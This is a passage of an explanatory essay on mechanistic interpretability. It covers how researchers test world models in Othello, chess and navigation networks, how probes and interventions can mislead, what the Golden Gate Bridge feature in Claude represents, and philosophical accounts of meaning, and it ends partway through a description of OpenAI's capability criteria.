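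A simpler probe also works if it looks for a different property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Their linear probes were right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares, against 75 per cent for black and white. The reason is that a disc's colour depends jointly on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, as in the XOR gate, and a linear probe cannot compute XOR. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer:

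x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α is the size of the change. The edit gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it. Because the edit is so simple, the probe or the editing procedure is unlikely to have done the computation credited to the network.

A network can also encode information without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that even a one-layer Othello network encoded the board linearly, but only deeper networks used that encoding to predict moves. More probing would not have revealed this difference. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report accuracies of up to 99 per cent in matching the models' features to the board. They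 call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work. It is stronger evidence that many kinds of network encode the board, but it does little to show whether they all use it.

### One procedure or many small rules

The interventions show that the trained network uses a representation of the board, but they do not show how it computes that representation. A person would update the board after every move. An eight-layer transformer cannot do this for a whole game, because it would need about one layer per move, and a game can have up to 60 moves.

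*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that roughly follows this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule applies to one part of one row and does not check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong. On the "bag of heuristics" reading, Othello-GPT combines many such rules, which correct one another's mistakes, and has no single procedure for the game.

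To test how widely this reading applies, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a rule made up of a few yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer, the rules accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity. They then tested whether the neurons did what the rules described. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that would make a move there legal, and silenced the neurons associated with the first. If the rules are right, this should make the move less likely when only the first pattern is present, but not when only the second is.

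Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with the first pattern, and in 0.76 per cent of those with the second. The tenfold difference shows that silencing the neurons did more than damage the network generally. But even with the first pattern, the probability stayed above a tenth of its original value in about two-thirds of positions, so other parts of the network must also support the move.

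The bag of heuristics and the board representation are compatible. The small rules may jointly compute the state of each square, and other rules may then use those states to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network also has another way to find legal moves. Late in the game, it often settled on the right ones before the layer where the probe could read the whole board correctly. Altering the board representation in these late positions still changed the moves as predicted, with 0.112 errors on average. An intervention can therefore show that a structure influences the output without showing that the network always depends on it.

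The result is mixed by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, who look for short descriptions. The states of the 64 squares summarize the game so far compactly, but the rules that compute them are not compact. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) shows that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc and moving out of turn. Information about the rules is therefore easy to read from the activations, but a probe alone cannot show how the network uses it.

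### Testing a world model through behaviour

Researchers often say that a network like Othello-GPT has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the states and rules behind its training data. If so, its behaviour should be consistent in ways that go beyond predicting the next move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why next-move accuracy is a weak test. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and they may choose any column that is not full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

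They propose two stricter tests. In the compression test, a model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. In the distinction test, it should identify the continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. They applied both tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using three sets of routes. Both tests are scored from 0 to 1, and the distinction column shows the share of distinguishing continuations the model identified.

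| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read correctly by probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first two models almost always found a valid route when nothing interfered. When Vafa and colleagues replaced each turn with a random legal one 10 per cent of the time, the models rarely reached their destinations. A probe could read the current intersection from the models' activations, yet the models usually failed to reach the destination from an unexpected intersection.

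The random-walk model is harder to judge. It failed half the compression tests but handled detours, even when they replaced half of its turns. The compression test is strict because a model fails on a pair of routes if just one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after the first route but not the second. A low score shows an inconsistency, which may or may not matter in use.

The same tests support the original claim about Othello-GPT, but only for the network trained on random games. It scored 0.98 on compression, and 97 per cent of its games stayed legal with 10 per cent detours. A network trained on championship games scored zero on compression, and 5 per cent of its games stayed legal. Random games include many legal moves that strong players would avoid, which may be why the network trained on them learned the rules better. Any claim that Othello-GPT has a world model therefore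 needs to specify the training data.

A network might also use a structure only for the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already used this law should have needed few examples. Instead, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the examples contained enough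 information.

The network may still have had a useful representation of orbits. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from geometric patterns, without a law of gravity, and the network may have done something similar. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 paper on why the gravitational law fails to appear, treats the cause as an open question.

Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks by giving every board a random label, training the networks on a few labelled games and checking whether different games that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708. The Othello training had not made the transformer more likely to rely on the board in a new task. The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves, which were all they had needed to predict. This is consistent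 with the earlier interventions, which tested what a network uses for its original task.

### Searching for failures in chess

Ordinary test games may also miss the positions in which a world model fails. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each and tested them against a program designed to provoke mistakes. On each turn, the program chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

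One model, trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 67 per cent of games against an opponent that played at random and in 97 per cent of games against the program. All 24 models made illegal moves, though some training methods and datasets made these failures much less common.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried choosing moves that made a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If a model relies on the board that the probe reads, corrupting that board should cause illegal moves. But for all 12 models trained on random games, this attack worked less well than playing at random. They conclude that the boards extracted by probes had no causal role in most of the models. However, their probes read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, the board was clearest before the last layer, so a chess model might use a board in an earlier layer and have only an unused copy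 in the last one.

### How internal evidence can mislead

A powerful probe can learn to compute a property itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the probe learns meaningless labels, such as a random category assigned to each word in a text. If the probe scores 97 per cent on the real property and 95 per cent on the random one, its success mostly reflects its own capacity to learn. If it scores 97 and 60 per cent, the network's activations probably make the real property easier to read. There is no fixed threshold for this difference, and even a large difference shows only that the information is accessible.

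Untrained networks can also appear to have structure, because random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained copy, but that baseline can be unreliable. The untrained baseline of Nanda and colleagues got only about 35 per cent of squares right, while guessing each square's most common state got 62 per cent. The nonlinear baseline of Li and colleagues, at about 74 per cent, is a fairer comparison, and the trained network still does far better.

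A large intervention can push activations outside their normal range and make the network behave in ways it otherwise never would. To guard against this, researchers can copy activations from another real input, make changes of the same size in random directions for comparison, and check that only the predicted behaviour changes. These precautions make accidental effects less likely but cannot rule them out.

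Even careful experiments may leave several explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as XOR, which a network can compute in at least two ways:

- check that at least one input is true, and that both are not
- check whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse

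The two procedures use different intermediate steps but always give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits (subsets of a network's parts) could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also found that several algorithms passed tests comparing their intermediate steps with the network's, and that one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

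Researchers can test two explanations against each other only if the explanations predict different results for some input or intervention. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there may be no single true way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can correctly describe a nerve cell as firing or as opening and closing channels in its membrane. But accepting more than one description makes more sense for descriptions at different levels than for rival accounts at the same level. If two circuits can each produce a dangerous behaviour, an engineer who disables only one may not stop the behaviour. When experiments can't narrow the explanations to one, researchers can still rely on whatever the remaining explanations have in common.

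To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers have to specify a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. They then copy activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, the mapping itself can supply the structure they are looking for. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm. They also obtained a perfect match with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task.

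Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a simple kind of mapping in advance, testing it on new inputs and trying it on untrained networks. But there is no general principle for how simple the mapping must be. A linear mapping may miss a structure that the network uses, as the first Othello probes did, while a more flexible one may find a structure that isn't there.

### How much a result should count

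The weight of a result depends on how much more likely it is if the network uses the structure than if it does not. In terms of odds,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | used) / P(result | not used)

As an illustration, suppose a network is equally likely to use the structure or not. Suppose also that probes succeed in 95 per cent of networks that use it and 80 per cent of those that do not, while interventions succeed in 70 and 10 per cent respectively.

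| Result | If the structure is used | If it is not | Probability of use after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Probe fails | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Intervention succeeds | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| Intervention fails | 30% | 90% | 25% |

A successful probe multiplies the odds that the network uses the structure by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, because the probe would probably succeed even if the structure were unused. A successful intervention multiplies those odds by 7. A failed probe is stronger evidence than a successful one, since failure is four times as likely if the network does not use the structure. But a probe may also fail because researchers looked for the wrong property.

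Good controls make a probe more informative by reducing false successes. If they cut the figure of 80 per cent to 30, a success would raise the probability to 76 per cent. Repeating the probe on more networks can add little. If the property is easy to read from any network of that kind, successes on seven networks all have the same cause and count for little more than one. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 for each network, which gives a probability of about 77 per cent, would then overstate the evidence.

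The prior probability also matters. A claim that a network follows one particular algorithm, out of many that would produce the same behaviour, might have a prior probability of only 5 per cent. The same successful intervention would then raise that probability to just 27 per cent.

Nobody has measured these success rates for large language models. Researchers can build small networks whose mechanisms they know completely, and could use them to measure how often each method gives a false result. But Singh and colleagues point out that hand-built networks do not show how trained networks solve their tasks, so the rates may not apply to trained networks.

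### What to require, and what is possible in 2026

A standard should accept a claim that an internal structure produces a capability only if researchers have done the following.

1. They named the structure, the behaviour and the range of inputs before the main test.
2. They compared any probe with the same probe on an untrained network and on meaningless labels.
3. They changed the structure and correctly predicted the new output, while a matched control change had much less effect.
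4. They deleted the structure and reported how much of the behaviour remained.
5. They tested the explanation on unfamiliar inputs, including some chosen to make it fail.
6. They tested the most plausible rival explanations and reported those that survived.

Taken together, the studies of Othello-GPT come close to meeting these requirements for the modest claim that a representation of the board helps the network choose legal moves. They do not meet them for the claim that the network has a single procedure for playing Othello. Othello-GPT was unusually easy to study because it has only about 25 million parameters and researchers could calculate the correct state of every square. For abilities such as planning or deception, no one has a comparable list of the internal states that a language model should contain.

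Large models are also much harder to describe completely. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Krakauer and colleagues, found that describing a model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in relatively simple contexts. Barez and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that methods for extracting features had been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. But they list features that change with the random seed among the known failures of one leading method, and say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most important safety failures that behavioural tests miss.

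Researchers can establish limited claims about large models, for example that strengthening a pattern of activations makes a behaviour more common on the inputs they tested. It is much harder to show that the pattern is the only cause, or that a model has no internal process of some dangerous kind. If a search for such a process finds nothing, the process may be absent, the probe may have been designed to detect a different form of it, or the model may produce the same behaviour in another way.

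## Whether an internal structure means anything

An intervention can show that a structure inside a network causes behaviour, but not that the structure stands for anything. Transformers, for example, rescale their activations before each layer. Removing that step would change most of a model's answers, yet nobody thinks the step stands for something. Claims that a model understands a subject usually depend on internal states with content, meaning states that stand for something and can be right or wrong about it.

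Researchers often blur the difference between a pattern of internal activity and the thing it responds to by calling both a "feature". Williams and colleagues recommend using philosophers' terms, which call the pattern the vehicle and what it represents the content. Someone can locate a vehicle exactly, and even use it to control a model, while being wrong about its content.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

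The best-known example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses it as a possible counterpart of a human concept. Features like this are hard to find because models seem to store many more features than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features.

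1. Researchers record the activations of one layer while the model processes a large amount of text.
2. They train a second network to reproduce those activations by way of a layer with far more neurons than the original. A penalty discourages the second network from using more than a few of these neurons at once.
3. For each of these neurons, they look at the inputs that activate it most and choose a label.

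One of the resulting features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, indirect descriptions of it and images of it. These responses alone don't show that the feature is specific to the bridge, since a feature for famous landmarks would respond to the same inputs. Suppose that one passage in 100,000 concerns the bridge, and that a feature activates on 99 per cent of those passages and 0.1 per cent of the others. Only about 1 per cent of its activations would then concern the bridge. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked what else activated the feature. It responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, but activated most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present.

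They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude ordinarily explained that it had none. With the feature turned up, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Four accounts of what the feature represents

Suppose a user describes Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, a red suspension bridge that looks very similar to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the feature activates strongly. Whether this activation is a mistake depends on what the feature represents, and philosophers have several accounts of what determines that.

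The simplest account appeals to correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire more likely, and the bridge feature carries information about whether a text concerns the bridge. But as Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models*, fire carries just as much information about smoke, and nobody would say that fire represents smoke. Correlation also leaves no room for error. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies or bees, and is correct in both cases. The bridge feature would likewise represent the Golden Gate Bridge or anything similar enough to activate it, so the Lisbon case would not be a mistake.

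Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two philosophers' attempts to repair this account. Fred Dretske counted only the information a state carries at the end of a learning period, which allows for mistakes afterwards. Jerry Fodor proposed that some causes of a thought depend on others. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. By Fodor's rule, the feature misrepresents the Lisbon bridge if that bridge activates it only because the Golden Gate Bridge does.

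Structural accounts compare internal states to a map, on which the distances between points correspond to the distances between places. Some support for this comparison comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that linear probes could read the approximate locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta trained on text. On a structural account, a model would misrepresent the Golden Gate Bridge if its internal map put the bridge closer to Los Angeles than to Oakland. In the Lisbon case, the mistake would be to put the Portuguese bridge at the point that corresponds to San Francisco.

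The same structure can fit several different things. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros that contained a single 1, along with a few examples naming its direction. After seeing examples of only some directions, the model could name the others, even when the researchers rotated the whole system of directions. GPT-3 evidently had a pattern of relations between north, south, east and west, but that pattern fitted the rotated world as well as the ordinary one. Only the examples in the prompt determined which way was north. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure must be combined with some other condition to determine what a state refers to.

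Other philosophers think a state gets its content from its functional role, the part it plays in a system's inferences. The bridge feature's role might include making Claude more likely to mention San Francisco, the year 1937 or the engineer Joseph Strauss. This account explains how "perpetual motion machine" can mean something even though no such machine exists. It has more trouble explaining mistakes. If the Lisbon text leads Claude to conclude that the bridge is in San Francisco, Claude may have drawn a false conclusion about a bridge, or its feature may have an unusual role and therefore an unusual meaning. To call it a mistake, defenders of the account have to say which connections determine the feature's meaning and which only express beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed a version of the account, also required a state to mediate between perception and action, and a text-only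 model has neither in any straightforward sense.

Selection accounts, also known as teleosemantics, explain a state's meaning by its history of selection. Toads have brain states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies and left more offspring, so the states have the function of detecting something, and they misrepresent when something else triggers them. Training also selects, because it keeps changes to the weights that reduce the loss. If training preserved the bridge feature because it improved predictions about the Golden Gate Bridge, then activating it for the Lisbon bridge is a mistake, however often it happens.

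This gives the clearest account of error, but the function can be ambiguous. Karen Neander takes the toad's state to represent small, dark, moving objects. On that view, a toad that snaps at a rolling pellet has not misrepresented anything, but it would have if the state represented flies. The bridge feature is similarly ambiguous, since training may have preserved it because it tracks a bridge or only because it tracks texts that continue in a certain way.

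### Harding's criteria

In 2023 Jacqueline Harding turned the main ideas in these theories into criteria that researchers can test. By these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions.

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Possible error: the pattern can be wrong about the property.

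Millière and Buckner apply such criteria to grammatical number. "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. A probe can test the first criterion by reading from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. An intervention can test the second by erasing this information, which researchers have found makes models worse at choosing the correct verb form.

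To test for error, researchers can look for a sentence where the subject is singular but the model chooses a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural", they change only that part of the activations to "singular" and see whether the verb changes too. If it does, this is evidence that the model chose the wrong verb because one of its internal states wrongly represented the subject as plural.

The bridge feature meets the condition on information. The evidence on use is weaker, because the experiment set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. It shows that the feature can control Claude's answers, but not that Claude relies on it when answering an ordinary question about the bridge. Lowering the feature during such questions would be a better test, particularly if answers about other bridges stayed the same.

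Claude's claim to be a bridge is false, but it is weak evidence that the feature can be in error, because disrupting the rescaling step would also make a model produce false statements, and that step represents nothing. A mistake Claude made without intervention would be better evidence. If the Lisbon text activated the feature, Claude placed the bridge in San Francisco, and lowering the feature corrected the answer, the feature would look like the source of the error. Even then, as Millière and Buckner point out, researchers need a theory of content to say what the correct state would have been.

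Yetman's conditions for representation are similar but do not separately require that error be possible. A state must carry information that the system can exploit, this information must enable reliable behaviour related to the thing represented, and the state must help cause that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printing factory but does not represent the ink, because the traveller does nothing that concerns it. The behaviour does not have to be successful, since a traveller who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. These conditions exclude many correlations that the system does not use, but they do not settle whether a language model's states represent the world or only text, which is the main question about the bridge example.

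### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz ask what kinds of understanding such mechanisms could support. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers by what is connected.

Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. The model also had more abstract features, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

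State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. Transformers seem to do much of this in the layers that follow the attention heads and process each token separately. The weights in these layers can link a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for San Francisco, so that activating the first activates the second. Beckmann and Queloz cite interventions indicating that models retrieve facts mainly in these layers. For facts that change, they cite Othello-GPT, whose representation of the board changes with each move. They also plotted the directions linear probes had found for the 64 squares, and neighbouring squares lay close together in a rough grid. This looks like the resemblance that structural accounts require, but they did not test whether the network uses the arrangement. Earlier researchers had also seen a fainter version of it in a control experiment with random data.

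Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule. The evidence that AI systems can have it comes from the small network that replaced its memorised answers with a general procedure for modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this procedure meets the main philosophical conditions for explanatory understanding because it relies on true mathematical relationships, unifies many cases and extends to new ones.

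That example is better evidence of organisation than of content. The network received 113 arbitrary tokens. Its procedure fits the numbers from 0 to 112 and the positions of a wheel with 113 notches equally well, if adding means turning the wheel further. Nothing inside the network favours either interpretation. One could reply that the network represents the pattern that numbers and wheels share, and that mathematics needs nothing more, but the same would be true of a pocket calculator. Beckmann and Queloz could distinguish the network from a calculator by the fact that it discovered its procedure, though this would appeal to its history and not to how it works now.

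Beckmann and Queloz's most important finding is that models contain good mechanisms alongside crude ones, often running at the same time, in what they call a "motley mix". When one Claude model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated a total of about 92 while another computed that the last digit was 5. Combining the two gave 95. Such a mix can work well, but it can also fail in odd ways. Researchers found a circuit in language models that checked whether an argument was logically valid, but the argument's subject matter could override its result. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument if it classed apples as institutions than if it classed them as fruits.

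Merullo and colleagues partly separated the two kinds of mechanism. They removed the parts of a model whose weights had little effect on the loss when averaged over many inputs, on the theory that each part served only a few cases. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

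A model can therefore contain a mechanism worthy of the word "understanding" and still answer a particular question without using it. Researchers can make more progress by asking which mechanism produced a given class of answers than by asking whether the model understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz also thought that models were weak at working out new rules after training, and cited the models' difficulties with ARC-AGI puzzles. The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 have made that evidence outdated, although they do not show how those models find the rules.

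### Whether text alone can supply meaning

Many sceptics accept that language models have complicated internal structures but deny that they mean anything. Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of this symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters, and nothing connects them to the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models face a version of this problem, with lists of numbers in place of characters.

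In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used another thought experiment to argue that language models cannot learn meaning from text alone. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in until it can imitate one of them convincingly, though it has never seen anything on land. One day, one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot know what the message is about because, like a language model trained only on text, it has learned only which words follow which. However well it predicts the conversation, it has no way to connect the word "tree" to trees.

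Goldstein and Levinstein reply that there is an indirect connection. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes a model's activations. Indirect connections are common in representation. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists infer the existence of things too small to see. They do not claim to know whether the octopus would represent the catapult. That would depend on the octopus's internal workings, which the thought experiment doesn't specify.

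Another reply draws on Saul Kripke's theory of names. In his theory, someone who believes only falsehoods about an ancient general can still refer to him by name, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him. Several philosophers argue that language models join such chains through their training text. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some defenders drop this requirement or argue that a model's design serves the same purpose as the intention.

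That argument is more convincing for a model's words than for its internal states. A photocopy of a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge still refers to the bridge, but nothing inside the photocopier does. So even if a chatbot's sentences have meaning, the bridge feature may not.

Coelho Mollo and Millière address internal states directly. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding": reference to things in the world, connection to the senses and movement, relations between words, successful communication, and a basis for knowledge. They argue that only reference is essential to the grounding problem, and that training can provide it. Millière and Buckner summarise the argument roughly as follows.

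1. A state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so.
2. Text carries information about the world, because people's dealings with the world shaped it.
3. Predicting the next token gives a model's internal states the function of tracking text, which is not enough.
4. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, and people prefer answers that are true.
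5. This further training preserves internal states that contribute to true answers, and so gives some of them the function of carrying information about the world.

If the argument works, the bridge feature could refer to the actual bridge even in a model that had never processed an image. A camera or a robot body would be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not, however, claim that language models understand anything.

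The weakest step is the fourth. People reward answers they believe to be true, and some of those answers are false. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is named after the strait it crosses. If most of the judges thought it was named after its colour, they would reward the wrong answer, and training would preserve the internal states that produced it. Those states might then have the function of tracking opinion instead of fact. Researchers could investigate this by finding questions that the judges usually got wrong and testing whether the relevant states matched the judges' answers or the correct ones. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the dependence on people explicit. It suggests that if reference arises in language models, it will be because human efforts to refer to things have left patterns in language that training turns into stable numerical relations.

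Some evidence suggests that text contains much of the world's structure. Models trained on images and models trained on text arrange their internal states in increasingly similar ways as they improve. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the best explanation is the one thing they have in common, the world. But people wrote the text and chose what to photograph, so the shared structure may partly reflect human interests. Much of the overall resemblance also disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for the size of the networks, though concepts that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be neighbours in another. Kim acknowledges that even a perfect match would not amount to understanding, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

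### The objection that models only predict text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, bases a different objection on what a language model is built to do. In Shanahan's view, someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next in human text. The model gives "Neil Armstrong" in the same way that it gives "the Shire" as the place Frodo Baggins returns to, although one answer is fact and the other is fiction. The difference matters to people who read the answers, but it plays no part in the model's basic operation.

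Shanahan anticipates the reply that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve a richer description. He argues that any such mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the model has no access to a reality against which it could check its words. He applies the same reasoning to training on human judgements, after which the model still predicts likely text, but text that people would approve of.

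Millière and Buckner call the general form of this argument the "redescription fallacy". It confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favored only traits that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet people can do geometry. Similarly, predicting text well may require a model to represent what the text is about. Shanahan's claim about mechanisms is also too strong. Othello-GPT only predicts the next move, yet the interventions on it showed that its predictions depend on a representation of the board.

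Part of the objection still stands, however. An Othello network can work out the state of the board from the moves in its prompt, but a language model asked whether Burundi lies south of Rwanda can't work out the answer from the prompt alone. Without outside help, it has to rely on what it learned in training, and it can't check whether that was right. Shanahan thinks that having beliefs requires being able to revise them in the light of evidence, and he does not rule out that a larger system built around a language model might do this. Many assistants can now search the web and run programs, so the objection may apply to the model but not to the assistant built around it.

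John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is an older argument to the same effect. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and Searle concludes that following a program is never enough for understanding. Kim replies that the example is persuasive largely because it pictures a fixed book of rules for separate symbols, whereas a neural network learns its own rules and places related words near one another. This reply weakens the intuition more than the argument, as Kim largely accepts, because someone could in principle do a network's multiplications by hand and still not understand a word of Chinese.

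### Whether researchers supply the labels themselves

A more practical worry is that the meaning comes from the people who study the network. In the last step of using a sparse autoencoder, a researcher reads a list of texts and names what they share, and many names may fit. Williams and colleagues note that the number and fineness of the features also depend on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Beckmann and Queloz cite a study in which sparse autoencoders produced interpretable results even from networks with random weights.

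Several groups trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and some described the result as reading the model's beliefs. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on the negations of the original statements, the probes did worse than chance. The researchers had labeled what the probes detected "true", but it was apparently something that usually went along with truth in the training examples, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

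Researchers can guard against this by listing rival labels and choosing inputs for which those labels imply different results. For the bridge feature, the list might look like this.

| Rival label | Input that would distinguish it from "Golden Gate Bridge" |
|---|---|
| Famous landmarks | A description of the Eiffel Tower |
| San Francisco | A history of Alcatraz |
| Red suspension bridges | A description of the bridge in Lisbon |
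| The words "Golden Gate" | A guide to Golden Gate Park |
| Descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge | None |

Interventions require similar care. Harding argues that one popular way of erasing a property from a network's activations cannot distinguish the intended property from others that accompany it. If erasing "the bridge" also erases "San Francisco", a change in the model's answers does not show which of the two the model was using.

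Good experiments could address much of the worry about labels by eliminating the first four rivals in the table, but they could not eliminate the last. Claude 3 Sonnet receives only text and images, so the bridge appears in its input only through descriptions or pictures. Whether the feature represents the bridge or only depictions of it depends on which account of content is right.

### Why the account of meaning has to come first

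Further evidence could change minds on both sides. The octopus argument suggests that a system trained only on text will fail when it has to reason about something truly new. Sceptics would have to give up that prediction if such models reliably worked out how newly invented devices would behave, while consistent failure would strengthen it. Those who think the bridge feature is a concept should become less confident if reducing its activation doesn't change Claude's answers about the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument would lose support if internal states followed human judges' opinions rather than the facts when the two differed.

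No experiment could decide between some of the accounts. If a network's random starting weights happened to match Claude's exactly, the two networks would have identical activations and give identical answers to the same prompts. On a selection account, Claude's bridge feature could represent the bridge while its double in the other network represented nothing, because no training process had selected it. On an account based on structure or functional role, either both features would represent the bridge or neither would. Evidence about how the networks work couldn't show which account is right, because both networks work in the same way.

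Researchers who cite a network's internal organisation as evidence of meaning should therefore say which account of content they are using before they run the test. Otherwise they can choose an account to suit the result, and no result could count against the claim that a feature means something. If the Lisbon text activated the bridge feature, for example, a defender could appeal to selection and call the activation a mistake, or appeal to correlation and conclude that the feature had always represented red suspension bridges.

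A standard should also require researchers to say what the state is supposed to represent, what would count as an error, and which other contents their tests have ruled out. Someone who adopts a selection account would need evidence about why training preserved the feature, perhaps from saved copies of the model. Someone who adopts a role account would need to trace the feature's effects on other features and on the model's answers. Researchers need none of this to make a purely practical claim, for example that turning the feature down stops Claude from mentioning the bridge.

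## When a capability matters for decisions

Developers and governments usually have to decide what to do about a capability before anyone knows how it works or whether the model understands anything. They may restrict who can use a model, delay its release or stop training. Many now rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which a developer or regulator must act. Whoever sets a threshold has to choose which capabilities to watch, what to compare them with, and how likely a capability must be before anyone acts.

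### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about which capabilities to watch. OpenAI watches a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
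3. Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: people cannot already bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
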